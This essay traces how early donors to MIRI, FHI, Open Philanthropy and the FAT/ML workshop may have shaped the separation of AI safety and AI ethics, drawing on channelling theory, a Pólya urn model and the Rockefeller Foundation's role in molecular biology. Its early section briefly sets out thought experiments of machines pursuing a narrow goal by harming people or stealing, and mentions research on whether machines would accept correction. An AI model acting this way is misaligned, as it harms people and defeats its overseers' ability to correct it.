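# How early philanthropic funding shaped the split between AI ethics and AI safety

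## What are AI ethics and AI safety, and who worked on them before the large grants?

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study the harm artificial intelligence can do. People in AI ethics work on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of systems already in use, such as software that ranks job applicants. People in AI safety work on keeping capable AI systems under control and aligned with human intentions, often to prevent a catastrophe. Both communities were tiny in 2014. Over the next five years, a few private donors paid for the first sizeable programmes in each. The donors disagreed about whether the main problem was the risk of a global catastrophe from systems nobody had yet built, or fairness and the public interest in systems that companies and governments were already using. The two communities have since grown large and stayed mostly separate,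 but it is an open question how much the early funding caused this.

### Control and justice

According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, safety researchers treat alignment, the fit between what a system does and what people want of it, as a problem of control, and ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. When a system goes wrong, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher looks at the institutions and history behind the system and asks whose interests the objective served.

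In a typical safety problem, an engineer gives a very capable machine one goal, to play chess as well as possible. The engineer writes the goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the machine takes whichever action it expects to score highest. The function scores only chess, so the machine may dismantle roads, power lines and human bodies to make more circuits and play better. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, uses this case to illustrate a danger that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had been describing since at least 2001. Hibbard adds a commercial version, in which a chief executive tells a machine to maximise profits. A human manager would weigh that order against norms such as "do not steal", but the machine would steal if it found a way round the legal penalties that made theft unprofitable. Hibbard thinks a longer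 list of prohibitions would not help much, because no set of rules can adequately describe human values, and that the machine would have to learn those values statistically.

A typical ethics problem arises when an employer uses a model to sort résumés. If the data include race, past racism in hiring will probably lead the model to mark some applicants down. Deleting the race column doesn't fix this, because other columns, such as zip code, carry much of the same information. In 2014, Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian defined precisely when enough of this information has been removed. They proposed ranking people within their own group and giving the model only the percentile. This gives a woman in the top tenth of women the same value as a man in the top tenth of men, whatever their raw scores. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*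 (2014), a post on the blog mathbabe, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil pointed out that this is essentially affirmative action, which she favoured. Deciding that the gap between two groups comes from unfair treatment and ought to go is harder than the arithmetic, and computer scientists have no special authority on it.

In both examples, someone has given a machine an objective that omits something people care about. The two communities differ on what to do next. The chess problem lends itself to mathematics and thought experiments, since nobody can observe such a machine. The résumé problem lends itself to audits of real systems, legal and sociological research, and testimony from the people the model turned down. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) finds that this difference persists a decade later, with interviews, participatory studies and other qualitative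 methods more established in AI ethics than in AI safety.

The two fields also publish differently. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) identifies two main venues for AI ethics, the annual conferences AIES (AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), which both began in 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it, and its researchers publish much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts.

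### People whom neither label fits

The labels "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are rough. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses them only "for the sake of convenience", and notes that alignment research sometimes counts as a third camp and sometimes as part of one of the other two. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, warn that broad descriptions of the two communities mischaracterise many of the people and organisations in them. Bo and her colleagues did not use the two labels in their survey of researchers, and instead sorted respondents as technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative.

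The labels are even more approximate for 2014, because few people had settled on them by then. Hibbard's book has "ethical" in its title, but he was affiliated with an AI safety institute. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work did most to make AI safety known, introduced the paperclip maximiser (a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips) in a 2003 paper, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Campos and Schiff describe machine ethics, the study of how to build values into machines, as an ancestor of AI ethics. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* also includes machine ethics, and traces the term to a 1987 article and the field to a 2005 symposium.

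Some projects deliberately covered both sets of concerns. In late 2014 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft provided the first funding for a hundred-year study at Stanford of AI's effects on society. Its founding paper listed 18 areas of research, and MIRI observed in its *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) that two of them amounted to the problem of controlling a superintelligence. A donor could evidently still fund both subjects through one project then.

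### AI safety at the end of 2014

In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford did almost all AI safety work. Together they spent about $1.75 million that year, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*.

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI, the older of the two, in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build a friendly, self-improving AI themselves. According to Campos and Schiff, the staff came to think around 2005 that a superintelligence might do enormous harm, even cause human extinction, and they turned to preventing that.

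The institute relied on gifts from individuals. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists the income for the year to February 2014: $525,000 in cryptocurrency from the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, $100,000 from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, and $690,000 from everyone else, including employers' matching gifts. Three men supplied more than half of the total. MIRI received no grants, though it had begun to apply for some. When the staff asked the larger donors how they had first come across the institute, 21 of about 35 named Yudkowsky's posts on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and four named the Harry Potter fan fiction he was publishing online. MIRI found it very difficult to attract donors who had not already spent time around these ideas or around effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find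 where money and work do the most good, so it decided to keep recruiting within those circles. AI safety's donors and researchers had therefore often read the same blogs well before any foundation took an interest in the field.

In 2014 MIRI raised $1,237,557, about a fifth of it from Thiel's foundation. MIRI was small enough for one gift to change its plans. Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, wrote in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) that McCaleb's one large gift had let the research programme advance sooner than planned. MIRI had one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by March 2015. In 2014 MIRI produced 14 technical papers and reports, mostly on the mathematics of idealised agents, including one on "corrigibility", the question of whether a machine would let its makers correct it.

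FHI had the prestige of a university, and its money came with more conditions. Bostrom founded it in 2005 after James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, gave Oxford more than £70 million for research on the coming century. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI's small share of the gift was enough for "a few people for three years". The institute's main project in those years was on the ethics of human enhancement and had European Union funding.

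Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, reports in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that between 2005 and 2016 about 60 per cent of its money came from Martin's school at Oxford, 20 per cent from the insurer Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. He quotes an old complaint that FHI had too little money from private philanthropists and so had "to chase academic funding pots", which obliged its researchers to do things they thought less relevant. Sandberg was an insider and admits that his account is not unbiased. But the Amlin grant supports the complaint, because it paid for a study of how insurers' shared risk models could fail together, which was useful but, by Sandberg's own description, not a natural fit.

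AI became a main subject at FHI partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, the extreme case of catastrophic risk, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Its chapter on AI grew until AI became the subject of the whole book. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers, and Bostrom published the book as *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. It argues that a machine far more intelligent than people might be impossible to control once it existed, so people must work out how to control it beforehand. The book became a bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Sam Altman, who helped found OpenAI the next year, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Two newer organizations, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in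 the United States, helped spread concern about the risks of AI. On 2 December 2014 Stephen Hawking told the BBC that advanced AI could end the human race.

### AI ethics at the end of 2014

Ten days after Hawking's interview, a group of computer scientists, lawyers and policy specialists met in Montreal to discuss discrimination by algorithms. They had no institute comparable to MIRI or FHI, but they could draw on older disciplines. Computer ethics had long dealt with the duties of people who design and run computers, and science and technology studies examines how society and technical systems shape each other. Scholars of law and media had also held a conference called Governing Algorithms at New York University in May 2013. Microsoft and an Intel research centre co-sponsored its successor, according to the Kurzweil Library's *Algorithms and Accountability Conference*, so some corporate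 money was present early.

A more political strand came from Washington, where David Robinson and Harlan Yu worked with civil-rights groups that feared automated decisions would bring back discrimination in a form nobody could see. They helped draft civil-rights principles for big data and contributed to a 90-day review of the subject that President Obama ordered at the start of 2014. The reviewers concluded that big data could do harm well beyond privacy, including discrimination that nobody intended, and asked for more technical expertise to stop such discrimination.

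Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised the Montreal workshop in response to that request. The workshop, Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), was held on 12 December 2014 as part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), a major machine learning conference. In their programme text, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, they asked how a classifier could stay accurate without discriminatory bias, what would count as a formal definition of fairness, and how an outsider could test an existing system for compliance with a policy. The text mentions machine learning, algorithms and big data, but not artificial intelligence.

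The speakers approached these questions from different directions. Hanna Wallach, a machine-learning researcher who had moved into computational social science, opened her talk, *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*, by remarking on the "very diverse backgrounds" in the room. Michael Tschantz reported an experiment he ran with Anupam Datta on Google's advertising. They used fresh browsers to simulate users who were identical except for sex, and recorded the advertisements each one received. The "men" saw far more advertisements for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000. Tschantz could not say whether Google or the advertiser was responsible, and because Google constantly changes its system, repeating the experiment an hour later might have given a different result. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted records that would let an authority prove it had applied the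 same algorithm to everyone. O'Neil noted that this would guarantee a fair procedure but would not show whether the algorithm itself was fair.

O'Neil had left a job in industry in 2011 to study such questions and knew of nobody else doing so at the time. A few technical papers did already exist, but the work was scattered. FAT/ML gave researchers a regular workshop, which held its fifth edition in Stockholm in July 2018. A full conference, FAT*, had opened at New York University that February. It built on FAT/ML and several similar workshops, received grants and gifts from outside organisations, and is now called FAccT.

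### How a foundation gives money away

A donor starts a foundation by setting money aside for charitable purposes, usually saying in general terms what it is for. Staff then turn that purpose into grants. A programme officer takes charge of one subject, gets to know the people working on it and recommends whom to fund. The officer may publish a call for proposals, which invites researchers to compete for money to work on a stated problem, or may approach someone promising directly. A grant can be restricted to one project, as Amlin's was at FHI, or given as general support, which an organisation's leaders can spend as they see fit. Some donors give a large sum to another organisation, which picks the final recipients. This is called regranting, and Tallinn used it in 2017 when he gave about $5 million to the grants programme of a charity in Berkeley. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors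 About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* explains that Open Philanthropy, which became the largest funder of AI safety, began as a joint project of Good Ventures, the philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates causes for donors. Good Ventures supplied the money, and GiveWell supplied much of the judgment about how to use it. In 2015 Open Philanthropy hired Dewey from the small field of AI safety research, and he became its programme officer for the risks of advanced AI.

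At each of these steps, somebody decides what the problem is and who is qualified to work on it. One such decision seldom matters much in a large field with many funders, but AI safety and AI ethics were both small before the large grants arrived. At the end of 2014, AI safety had two institutes and a circle of donors who knew one another from the internet, while AI ethics had a workshop and a White House report to respond to. The two communities already differed in their disciplines, their readers and even their words for the technology.

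## How can an early funder shape a research field?

A funder can shape a young research field by wording a call for proposals, choosing reviewers and grantees, founding centres, training people who later hire others, and naming the subject. Most theory about this comes from studies of civil-rights organisations, competing technologies and older academic disciplines.

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) treat a new field as a kind of social movement, in which researchers organise to pursue work that their disciplines resist. Such a movement is more likely to emerge when eminent researchers are unhappy with the main intellectual tendencies of the day. It is more likely to succeed if it has access to money, jobs and prestige, if its members regularly meet potential recruits, and if they describe their ideas in terms that matter to people already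 in the discipline. A donor can pay for jobs and workshops directly, but it is much harder to make eminent researchers unhappy with their field, so even a generous donor depends on discontent that already exists.

At least one AI safety organisation, MIRI, knew of Scott Frickel's theory of intellectual movements before the large grants. Muehlhauser interviewed Frickel for MIRI's website in July 2014 (*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser 2014). Frickel said that scientists are largely mistaken to think the best new ideas drive science, and that ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances to support them.

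### The wording of a call

Suppose a computer scientist studies why image classifiers fail on unusual inputs. If a donor asks for ways to keep future machines under human control, she can present these failures as early examples of systems doing what their makers did not intend. If a donor asks for ways to detect discrimination, she can test whether the classifier fails more often on darker-skinned faces. Both projects use the same expertise but will lead her to different collaborators, papers and conferences.

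A historian can look for the effect of a funding call's wording by comparing what applicants published before the call, what they proposed, and what they published afterwards. Some applicants will have rewritten only their introductions, which is weak evidence of influence. A new method, dataset or group of co-authors is much stronger evidence. Rejected proposals would also help, because they show what applicants thought the donor wanted and what the donor turned down. However, foundations seldom publish them.

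### The choice of reviewers and grantees

A donor can change a field by funding some of its members and not others, even if nobody changes their mind. The sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert called this channelling in a 1986 study of the American civil-rights movement. They used newspaper records of protests and data on the funding of civil-rights organisations to examine whether outside money had started the movement, and whether it had co-opted or channelled it. Co-optation means that leaders give up their aims in return for support. Under channelling, leaders may keep their aims, but groups whose aims and methods suit the donors grow faster than others.

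Jenkins and Eckert found that people mobilised before outside money arrived, so donors cannot have started the movement. They concluded that donors had channelled it towards professional organisations. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture slides that summarises the study, also covers evidence that militancy by radicals increased funding for moderates. Radicals could therefore affect how much foundations gave, and to whom, even if no foundation would fund them.

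Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, argues that a funder's influence was a principal reason the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) turned towards fighting school segregation. In 1916 the NAACP was running a large campaign against lynching and mob violence, which its leaders thought they had to stop before they could make progress on anything else. By 1925 it was badly short of money and had no prospect of a big donor for that campaign. The Garland Fund, a foundation, then offered the largest donation the NAACP had ever received, and tied it to education. A joint committee oversaw the grant, but its structure gave the fund the greater say. Francis calls this influence "movement capture". She expects funders to have most influence when an organisation is young and funders are scarce, or when its finances are unstable.

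Francis supports the argument with the minutes of eleven NAACP board meetings a year from 1911 to 1940. She read them all and counted how often the board discussed racial violence, education, labour and voting before the fund was involved, while the fund's influence grew, and in the decade after the grant. The minutes are good evidence of what the leaders wanted before the money came, but they can't fully separate the grant's effect from other changes in those years. Recorded lynchings fell during the 1920s, which may have made another priority easier to accept. The NAACP was also still lobbying for a federal anti-lynching law in the 1930s.

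Donors and grantees may also agree from the start. HistPhil's *Movement Capture and the Long Arc of the Black Freedom Struggle* (2020) contrasts simple co-optation with the historian Karen Ferguson's account of the 1960s, in which the Ford Foundation and the Congress of Racial Equality already shared much moderate liberal thinking. When a foundation funds people who already agree with it, their agreement is not evidence that the foundation changed their views, though its money may still have helped them outgrow their rivals.

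Lists of a donor's reviewers and grantees are useful only alongside a list of the people the donor could have chosen. If the funded researchers held the same views before the grant, and their share of posts and papers rose afterwards, the donor probably channelled the field. If instead their priorities moved towards the donor's, and letters or minutes record them objecting, capture is more plausible.

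### The founding of centres

The theory that organisations keep features from the time they were founded comes from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. In *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), an essay dating from 1965, he argues that founders can use only the organisational forms available in their time. If a form works well enough, people keep it and eventually treat it as the proper way to run that type of organisation. Later sociologists named this imprinting.

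An early funder can shape a field by choosing where to house a research centre. If a donor puts the centre in a philosophy faculty, philosophers will probably sit on its appointments committee and judge candidates by the standards of philosophy. The first director of a centre in a law school will know more lawyers than programmers. These patterns can continue even if nobody at the centre remembers what the donor wanted.

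A historian can identify a centre's original design from its founding agreement, its first job advertisements and the disciplines of its first staff, then check how much of that design survives after the first donor and director have gone. But Stinchcombe's argument is mainly about the period in which an organisation begins, rather than who paid for it. If centres founded at the same time with different donors are all alike, the period explains the likeness better than the donors do.

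### The training of people who later hire others

The economic historian Paul David used the history of the standard typewriter keyboard to describe how training can preserve an early choice (*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, 1985). Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870, partly to stop its typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had only about 5,000 machines with his QWERTY layout, and rivals soon had designs that did not jam in the same way. But late in that decade, the inventors of touch typing adapted it to Sholes's layout. Employers then bought the keyboard that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so by about 1905 the main makers of other machines were also offering QWERTY.

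A doctoral student spends years learning one set of methods, and if she later runs a group, she can most easily supervise and judge people who use them. A fellowship programme for ten students may therefore have a larger effect in fifteen years, when some of them sit on hiring committees, than while the money lasts. Historians could trace this effect through the chain of supervisors, students and appointments in people's CVs. They would want to know whether former fellows hired others from the programme more often than the supply of candidates would explain, and whether the fellows had chosen their subject before they applied.

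### The naming of a field

A name for a field lets people who have never met find one another and lets a university advertise a post. *New academic fields as social movements* (2005) argues that a new field must also win legitimacy from established academics by persuading them and following the norms and standards of neighbouring disciplines. A donor can help by attaching a respectable name to a programme at a well-known university.

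The sociologist Tim Bartley thought that research on channelling paid too much attention to how donors moderate individual groups. In a 2007 study of forest certification, the labelling of wood from well-managed forests, he showed how several foundations coordinated their grants to build a whole field of organisations around certification. They drew in both radical and moderate environmental groups. Some of these groups kept protesting against retailers, but their protests now supported certification by creating demand for certified wood.

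Comparing when a field's name first appeared in grant descriptions, conference titles, courses and job advertisements shows whether donors introduced the name or adopted it. The name affected the field's membership if researchers with similar problems and methods stayed out because of it, but it had little effect if researchers only relabeled their old work.

### Path dependence

The effects of all these mechanisms could soon disappear, so an early grant matters decades later only if something keeps reproducing its effect. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, complains that "path dependence" often means little more than that history matters. He uses the term only for processes in which each step in one direction makes another more likely, because switching becomes harder.

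Pierson takes four sources of self-reinforcing processes from the economist Brian Arthur, and all of them have counterparts in research. High set-up costs give people a reason to keep using a laboratory or institute that already exists. Researchers get better at a method by practising it. They benefit from working on the same subjects as others because they need reviewers, co-authors and conferences. They also try to guess which subject will have jobs in five years, and acting on those guesses can help make them come true.

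*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) shows how these forces can produce a winner. In its model, two kinds of people arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. One kind prefers A and the other prefers B, but both technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. Suppose the first kind values A 10 units more than B, and each existing user adds one unit to a technology's value. Once B is more than 10 users ahead, even people who prefer A choose B, so everyone does from then on. If adoption adds nothing to a technology's value, people keep following their own preferences, and a chance early lead has no lasting effect.

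### A worked example

We can calculate the effect of an early grant with a simpler model, the Pólya urn. An urn starts with some red and some black balls. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. In a research field, the balls are researchers, the colours are agendas, and each newcomer joins an agenda with a probability equal to its current share of researchers.

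Suppose a field has two safety researchers and two ethics researchers, and each newcomer joins a side with probability equal to that side's current share. If the first newcomer joins safety, the second joins safety with probability 3/5, and if he does, the third does so with probability 4/6. Each later arrival changes the shares less, so they eventually settle, but nobody can predict where. Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (2007) gives the general result for this kind of process. Applied here, if the field starts with *a* safety researchers and *b* ethics researchers, the long-run safety share follows a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, with mean *a*/(*a* + *b*) and variance *ab*/[(*a* + *b*)²(*a* + *b* + 1)]. With two researchers on each side, the mean is 50 per cent and the standard deviation is √(4/80), or about 22 percentage points.

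Now suppose a donor pays for four extra safety posts at the start, so that there are six safety researchers and two ethics researchers. The average long-run share of safety rises to 6/8, or 75 per cent. It stays there because newcomers, on average, reproduce the shares they find. The next researcher joins safety with probability 6/8, which raises its share to 7/9; otherwise the share falls to 6/9. The probability-weighted average of these outcomes is again 6/8. If the donor had waited until there were 50 researchers on each side, the same four posts would have raised the average only to 54/104, or 52 per cent.

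| Safety and ethics researchers at the start | Average long-run safety share | Standard deviation | Chance that safety ends with at least 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 50% | 22 points | 16% |
| 6 and 2 | 75% | 14 points | 56% |
| 50 and 50 | 50% | 5 points | under 0.1% |
| 54 and 50 | 52% | 5 points | under 0.1% |

Early money can matter far more than late money. In the larger field, a donor would need to add 100 safety posts to bring the average to 75 per cent, 25 times as many as at the start. These numbers are invented, but at the beginning of 2014 AI safety was about as small as the starting field in this example.

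A lopsided outcome can also arise by chance. If each side starts with two researchers and there is no donor, one side ends up with at least three quarters of the field in 31 per cent of cases. A historian who finds that one agenda dominates a field and received an early grant has therefore not yet shown that the grant caused the dominance.

All of this depends on newcomers following the existing shares. If they choose by tossing a coin instead, an agenda that starts with six researchers against two will have an average share of just 50.2 per cent by the time the field has 1,000 people. Even a little mixing eventually removes the advantage. Pemantle describes a variant in which each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour, and the shares still end up at half and half. This can take a very long time, however. If nine newcomers in ten copy the agenda of a randomly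 chosen researcher and the tenth takes the opposite one, the average lead in share halves only when the field has grown about thirtyfold. A pattern that has lasted ten years may therefore be permanent or may be fading slowly, and it is impossible to tell which from the shares alone.

### Objections to the model

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the theory of path dependence and its standard example, David's account of the keyboard. They argued that markets rarely stay with an inferior technology if a better one is available, because investors can profit by backing the better one. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001) reviews the long dispute over the keyboard. Pierson replies that the profit argument is much weaker outside markets, where nobody can patent an institution or sell shares in its long-term benefits. Philanthropy is closer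 to Pierson's case, although a government or a second donor can still notice and fund a neglected subject.

The dispute with Liebowitz and Margolis is mostly about whether the outcome was inefficient. Even if they are right, an early grant could have changed the sizes of AI ethics and AI safety. Page (2006) gives a more relevant warning in *Path Dependence*, where he observes that people now apply the term "path dependence" to almost any process in which they can find or claim increasing returns. David himself wrote that his story could not establish how much of the world works this way.

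The urn model also leaves out two things that matter for AI. The first is whether another donor would have paid for the four posts anyway, in which case the grant had no effect on the shares. The second is whom researchers talk to. Two communities of equal size may never read each other's work, while a small group may be well integrated into a large one. The model can help to explain why one agenda became bigger than another, but to explain why the two communities became separate, we have to look at the centres, the training, the names and the choice of grantees.

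### Four tests of a funder's influence

The historical cases, beginning with the Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology, and the evidence on AI have to meet the same tests.

One test of a funder's influence is timing. The field must change after the money arrives, or at least after researchers know it is coming, and the delay must suit the mechanism. A call for proposals can change what researchers propose within months, while a fellowship programme needs years to affect who gets hired. Jenkins and Eckert found that civil-rights protests came before the grants, so donors could have channelled the movement but could not have started it.

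The content of a field's work is a stricter test of a donor's influence than timing, because a donor who enters a field that is already growing will pass the timing test without having done anything. The content test requires that the field moved towards what was distinctive in the donor's framing and away from what its members had been planning. The NAACP's turn to education is fairly strong evidence of influence, because its leaders had said on record that they cared more about something else. Ford's support for an organisation that already shared its outlook is much weaker evidence.

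A change counts as persistent only if it outlasts the original grant. If the same donor is still paying, the pattern may only reflect current funding, so the most useful cases are those in which the donor left, changed its mind or came to provide only a small share of the money. Pierson adds that a historian should identify what the political scientists Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier called the "mechanisms of reproduction", the ordinary activities that keep a pattern going after its original cause is gone. For AI, that means looking at who hires, reviews and teaches now that the funding sources have changed.

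The hardest test to meet is comparison with unfunded work, which is used to estimate what would have happened without the grant. Good comparisons include applicants whom the donor narrowly rejected, similar researchers in countries where it made no grants, and neighbouring subjects that it ignored. If these moved in the same direction and at the same speed as the funded field, the donor probably made little difference. Frickel told Muehlhauser that single case studies reveal little about the wider conditions in which intellectual movements arise, and he wanted explicitly comparative research. Comparison is also needed because, as the urn shows, a single field could have become lopsided by luck.

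## Did the Rockefeller Foundation create molecular biology?

Molecular biology explains living things by the structure and behaviour of their molecules, especially proteins and DNA. Writers on philanthropy often treat it as one foundation's creation. *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology*, from the donor association Philanthropy Roundtable, credits the foundation with rooting the field "almost singlehandedly". Historians are more divided. The foundation did back the subject early, pay for many of its instruments and give it its name. But some scientists had the same idea before the money arrived. The discipline that took shape in the 1950s and 1960s also included problems the foundation had not chosen, and governments were by then paying for much of the research.

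### Weaver's programme

Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin, became the foundation's director for the natural sciences in 1932. Until then, Rockefeller officers had mostly avoided choosing research projects, because they feared critics would accuse a rich foundation of dictating to scientists. They paid for buildings and endowments, and let committees of scientists select the fellows. According to the historian Robert Kohler's *The Management of Science* (1976), one Rockefeller board granted $16 million to the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, but only 1.6 per cent of it went directly to research. By the mid-1920s, American universities had outgrown this kind of help. The foundation could no longer afford to influence all of academic science, so it decided to concentrate on part of it.

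The foundation could easily have chosen a different subject. A small programme in "human biology", which included research on race and the brain, had ended in the reorganisation of 1928. In 1930 its president, Max Mason, hired a plant physiologist, Herman Spoehr, who proposed work on the basic science behind agriculture and forestry. Spoehr resigned within a year. Mason then turned to Weaver, an old colleague, who believed the future of physical science lay in its application to biology. Kohler concludes that the choice of field was a historical accident that depended on Weaver's preferences and his sense of where science was going.

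Weaver's first plan also covered psychology, mathematics and the earth sciences. Money was short in the Depression, and Mason cut nearly everything except "vital processes", the physics and chemistry of living things. Weaver justified this focus by arguing that people had learned to control inanimate nature faster than to understand life. He later called the programme "experimental biology". In his section of the foundation's annual report for 1938, quoted in CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations*, he announced "a new branch of science" called molecular biology. He meant the use of physical techniques such as X-rays, radioactive isotopes and ultracentrifuges to study living matter, according to *Molecular biology*, an entry in an online bibliography of medical history.

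Weaver worked mainly through project grants, typically about $6,700 a year for three years. He or his staff looked for a biological problem that a physical technique might help to solve, and for scientists from different disciplines who would work on it together. By the end of 1934 he had selected 39 projects, 31 of them in the United States. At Columbia University, Harold Urey and a group of biologists and biochemists received money to work with heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Biochemists could build this hydrogen into a food molecule, feed the molecule to an animal and trace the atoms. Niels Bohr, George de Hevesy and August Krogh received a grant to do similar work in Copenhagen with radioactive isotopes. In Sweden, The Svedberg used Rockefeller money to develop the ultracentrifuge, which spins a solution so fast that its large molecules sink, at speeds that depend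 on their size and shape. The foundation also paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States.

When Weaver retired, he gave his programme's total spending in a review for the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report, 1958* (1958). From 1932 to the beginning of 1959 the programme appropriated $88.3 million, about a third of it for agriculture, which it added in the 1940s. Experimental biology proper received $48.9 million. Nearly half of that was basic support for biology as a whole, while work that joined biology to physics received only $3.3 million. Of the $88.3 million, 62.5 per cent paid for research in universities and other laboratories and 13.5 per cent for fellowships. About 1,400 people held fellowships or scholarships in the natural sciences and agriculture.

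The programme's admirers also point to Nobel prizes. By one common count, the foundation had funded the winners of 15 of the 18 prizes for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965, and Weaver put the average wait between grant and prize at over nineteen years. These long waits show that the officers were not simply backing people who were already famous. But the count doesn't measure how much the grants helped. If Weaver had supported five in six of the most promising laboratories, his grantees would have won about five in six of the prizes even if his money had made no difference. Some lists also include winners from well outside his programme. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller's Other Pipeline* includes Otto Warburg, who won in 1931, before Weaver arrived.

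### The historians' dispute

Kohler, working from the foundation's own memoranda and letters, argues that Weaver created the role of "manager of science", someone who set priorities for a large area of research, looked for its weak points and found people to strengthen them. The files support this well, partly because they include complaints colleagues made at the time. In 1934 the trustee Raymond Fosdick led a review of the foundation's work, and wrote that if a foundation announced an interest in astronomy or anthropology, plenty of institutions would develop a zeal for it. Simon Flexner, who ran the separate Rockefeller Institute, expected Weaver's plan to tempt scientists away from their own problems. He said he could point to projects that applicants seemed to have proposed because they suited the foundation's scheme, not because they were feasible. Flexner was not a neutral observer,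 since he let his own scientists choose their problems, but he was describing how a funding call changes what people propose.

In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), Lily Kay argues that molecular biology developed as leading scientists and their sponsors steered biology towards a shared vision of science and society, in which knowledge of life would help experts control human behaviour. She also holds that the programme narrowed biology by favouring problems that scientists could reduce to molecules.

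The clearest evidence for the social part of Kay's argument is Weaver's February 1934 report to the trustees. He asked whether genetics could become good enough to "breed, in the future, superior men", whether people could bring sex under rational control, and whether science could "rationalize human behavior". These questions fitted the foundation's wider programme, which then presented the natural and medical sciences as a joint effort on the "science of man". But Weaver also had to persuade trustees who doubted that basic research was useful in a depression, one of whom wanted to spend a large part of the foundation's money on a study of crime. In 1937 Fosdick, by then president, moved research on sex and hormones to the medical division, and Weaver, rather relieved, turned further towards chemistry. Kay's claim is therefore convincing for the aims of the early programme, but it is harder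 to show that those aims affected laboratory work, such as how chemists used the ultracentrifuge.

In his 1958 review, Weaver admitted that he was probably too enthusiastic about the parts of biology that suited precise measurement, and that he found it hard to get excited about systematics, the classification of living things. His admission shows a bias in the choice of grants and is some evidence that the programme was narrow. To show that this bias narrowed biology as a whole, a historian would also need to find that it reduced jobs or research in the neglected subjects. The large amount of general support for biology makes such a reduction less likely.

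In 1982, Pnina Abir-Am challenged the foundation's reputation on different grounds. García Deister (2011), in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*, describes Abir-Am's argument and the replies to it. Abir-Am argued that Weaver's policy was mainly technology transfer, which paid selected scientists to apply the tools of physics to biology. She called this a "colonisation" of biology by physics. It sped up the study of life at the molecular level, but in her view it did not give molecular biology its identity as a discipline, which emerged in the 1960s. She based this on how the foundation had carried out its policy and on the gap between the techniques it promoted in the 1930s and the later discipline.

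Four historians replied in 1984. Edward Yoxen argued that the foundation had selected problems and experimental systems as well as tools, and had tried to change what biologists would accept as an explanation. John Fuerst similarly thought that physics had helped to define the new discipline's problems. Ditta Bartels asked whether the policy had succeeded, and Robert Olby looked at Weaver's support for William Astbury and Linus Pauling.

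Weaver's later writing supports part of what Yoxen said. In a 1958 review, he wrote that biologists could reach the most powerful explanations only by going below the cell to molecules and atoms. But in the same review he rejected the idea that physical science would eventually absorb all of biology, and the National Library of Medicine describes a letter in which he doubted that the reductionism of modern physics suited the study of life.

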